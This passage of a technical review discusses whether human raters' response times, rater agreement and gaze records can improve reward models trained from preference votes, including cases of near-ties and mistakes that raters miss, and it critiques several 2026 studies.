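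Raters may also want different things. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A with a drift rate of 1, and 40 percent prefer B with a drift rate of 3. With a boundary of 1, A gets 53 percent of the votes, but the average drift rate favors B by 0.6. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for recovering this average from anonymous votes and their response times. B's supporters vote faster, taking a third of a second on average compared with three-quarters for A's, and the method gives very fast votes more weight. It works even if each rater votes only once, but it assumes that all raters are equally cautious. If they aren't, it gives hasty raters more weight than careful ones.

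Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining the model. They prove that a simplified language model can't always do this from votes alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times solves the problem. But they go too far in calling the task impossible without response times, because their proof concerns a model that can only combine the examples in a fixed, linear way. If the Bradley–Terry formula held and the examples were varied enough, ordinary logistic regression could learn the person's rewards from votes alone.

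The methods' results depend on where the response times came from:

| Method | Source of the times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulations fitted to three sets of real choices and times | Found people's favorite options more reliably than with choices alone |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulations based on an existing reward model for images | More accurate scores than with choices alone |
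| *ResponseRank* | Simulations | Matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 percent of the data |
| *ResponseRank* | Real raters of language-model answers | Times were not a useful signal |
| Echenique and colleagues | Simulations, and real choices between earlier and later payments | Did as well as a version that knew the boundary |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulations | Accuracy for a new kind of person rose from 69 to 88 percent |
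| Sun and colleagues | 42 real people choosing food | Accuracy for new people rose from 63 to 71 percent, with 16 examples each |

Most of the simulations generated response times from the drift-diffusion model, which the methods mostly assume, so good results there are not surprising. The food choices are better evidence, but choosing a snack takes little reading and the chooser knows what the snacks taste like.

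Only one of these tests used the response times of people judging a language model's answers. It used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* suggests that response times may have failed there because raters also spent time grading and justifying their choices. Agreement between the four raters who judged each pair worked better, improving the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. Raters' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

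However, rater agreement doesn't reveal hidden mistakes, because four raters who all miss a mistake may split evenly, just as they would if the two responses were almost equally good.

### Near-ties and unnoticed differences

Xing argues that response times could help with this problem, and supports this with data from an earlier perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the bars, on a scale from 0 to 3.

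A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and by how much (a fair coin toss carries one bit), but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing concludes that response time contains the information needed to distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that raters haven't resolved.

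The data don't support that conclusion, because the large differences in this experiment were easy to see. The data show that people are faster when they can see a large difference than when there is no difference. But a language model's trainers need to distinguish cases with no difference from cases with a large difference that raters can't see, and both slow people down.

Xing notes that repeated votes reveal only the product of attention and the gap. In the drift-diffusion model, we can't use response times to separate the two factors either, as with the bandages and the scrawled dose.

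The participants also differed a great deal in eyesight or effort. A given gap affected the log odds six times as much for some people as for others. A more relevant test would compare someone who barely sees a large gap with someone who clearly sees a small one, in cases where both are right equally often. If they also took equally long to respond, response time would not show which gap was larger.

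Hidden mistakes might speed raters up, because a rater who doesn't suspect one may pick the more confident-sounding answer within seconds. A program that treats fast choices as strong preferences would then give that choice extra weight. A rater who does suspect a mistake may search for a long time, find nothing and choose at random, and the program would treat the slow choice as a sign of indifference.

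Records of where raters look could be more useful. In the experiment with the bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step in the true gap. However, people may also look longer at an option because they are about to choose it. If raters never looked at the line with the wrong dose, an even split can't mean that they thought the dose was unimportant. But an observer can conclude this only if they know which line matters.

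Xing recommends experiments that vary how much time, information and AI assistance raters get. Suppose a random half of raters see two medical answers as usual, and the other half also get a pharmacist's notes on the doses. If the answers differ in value by 4 and the notes raise attention from 0.02 to 0.5, the share who prefer the better answer will rise from 52 to 88 percent. If the answers are equally good, accurate notes should leave the split even. A rise would therefore show a hidden difference but not its size, since a gap of 2 with twice the attention in both groups would produce the same votes.
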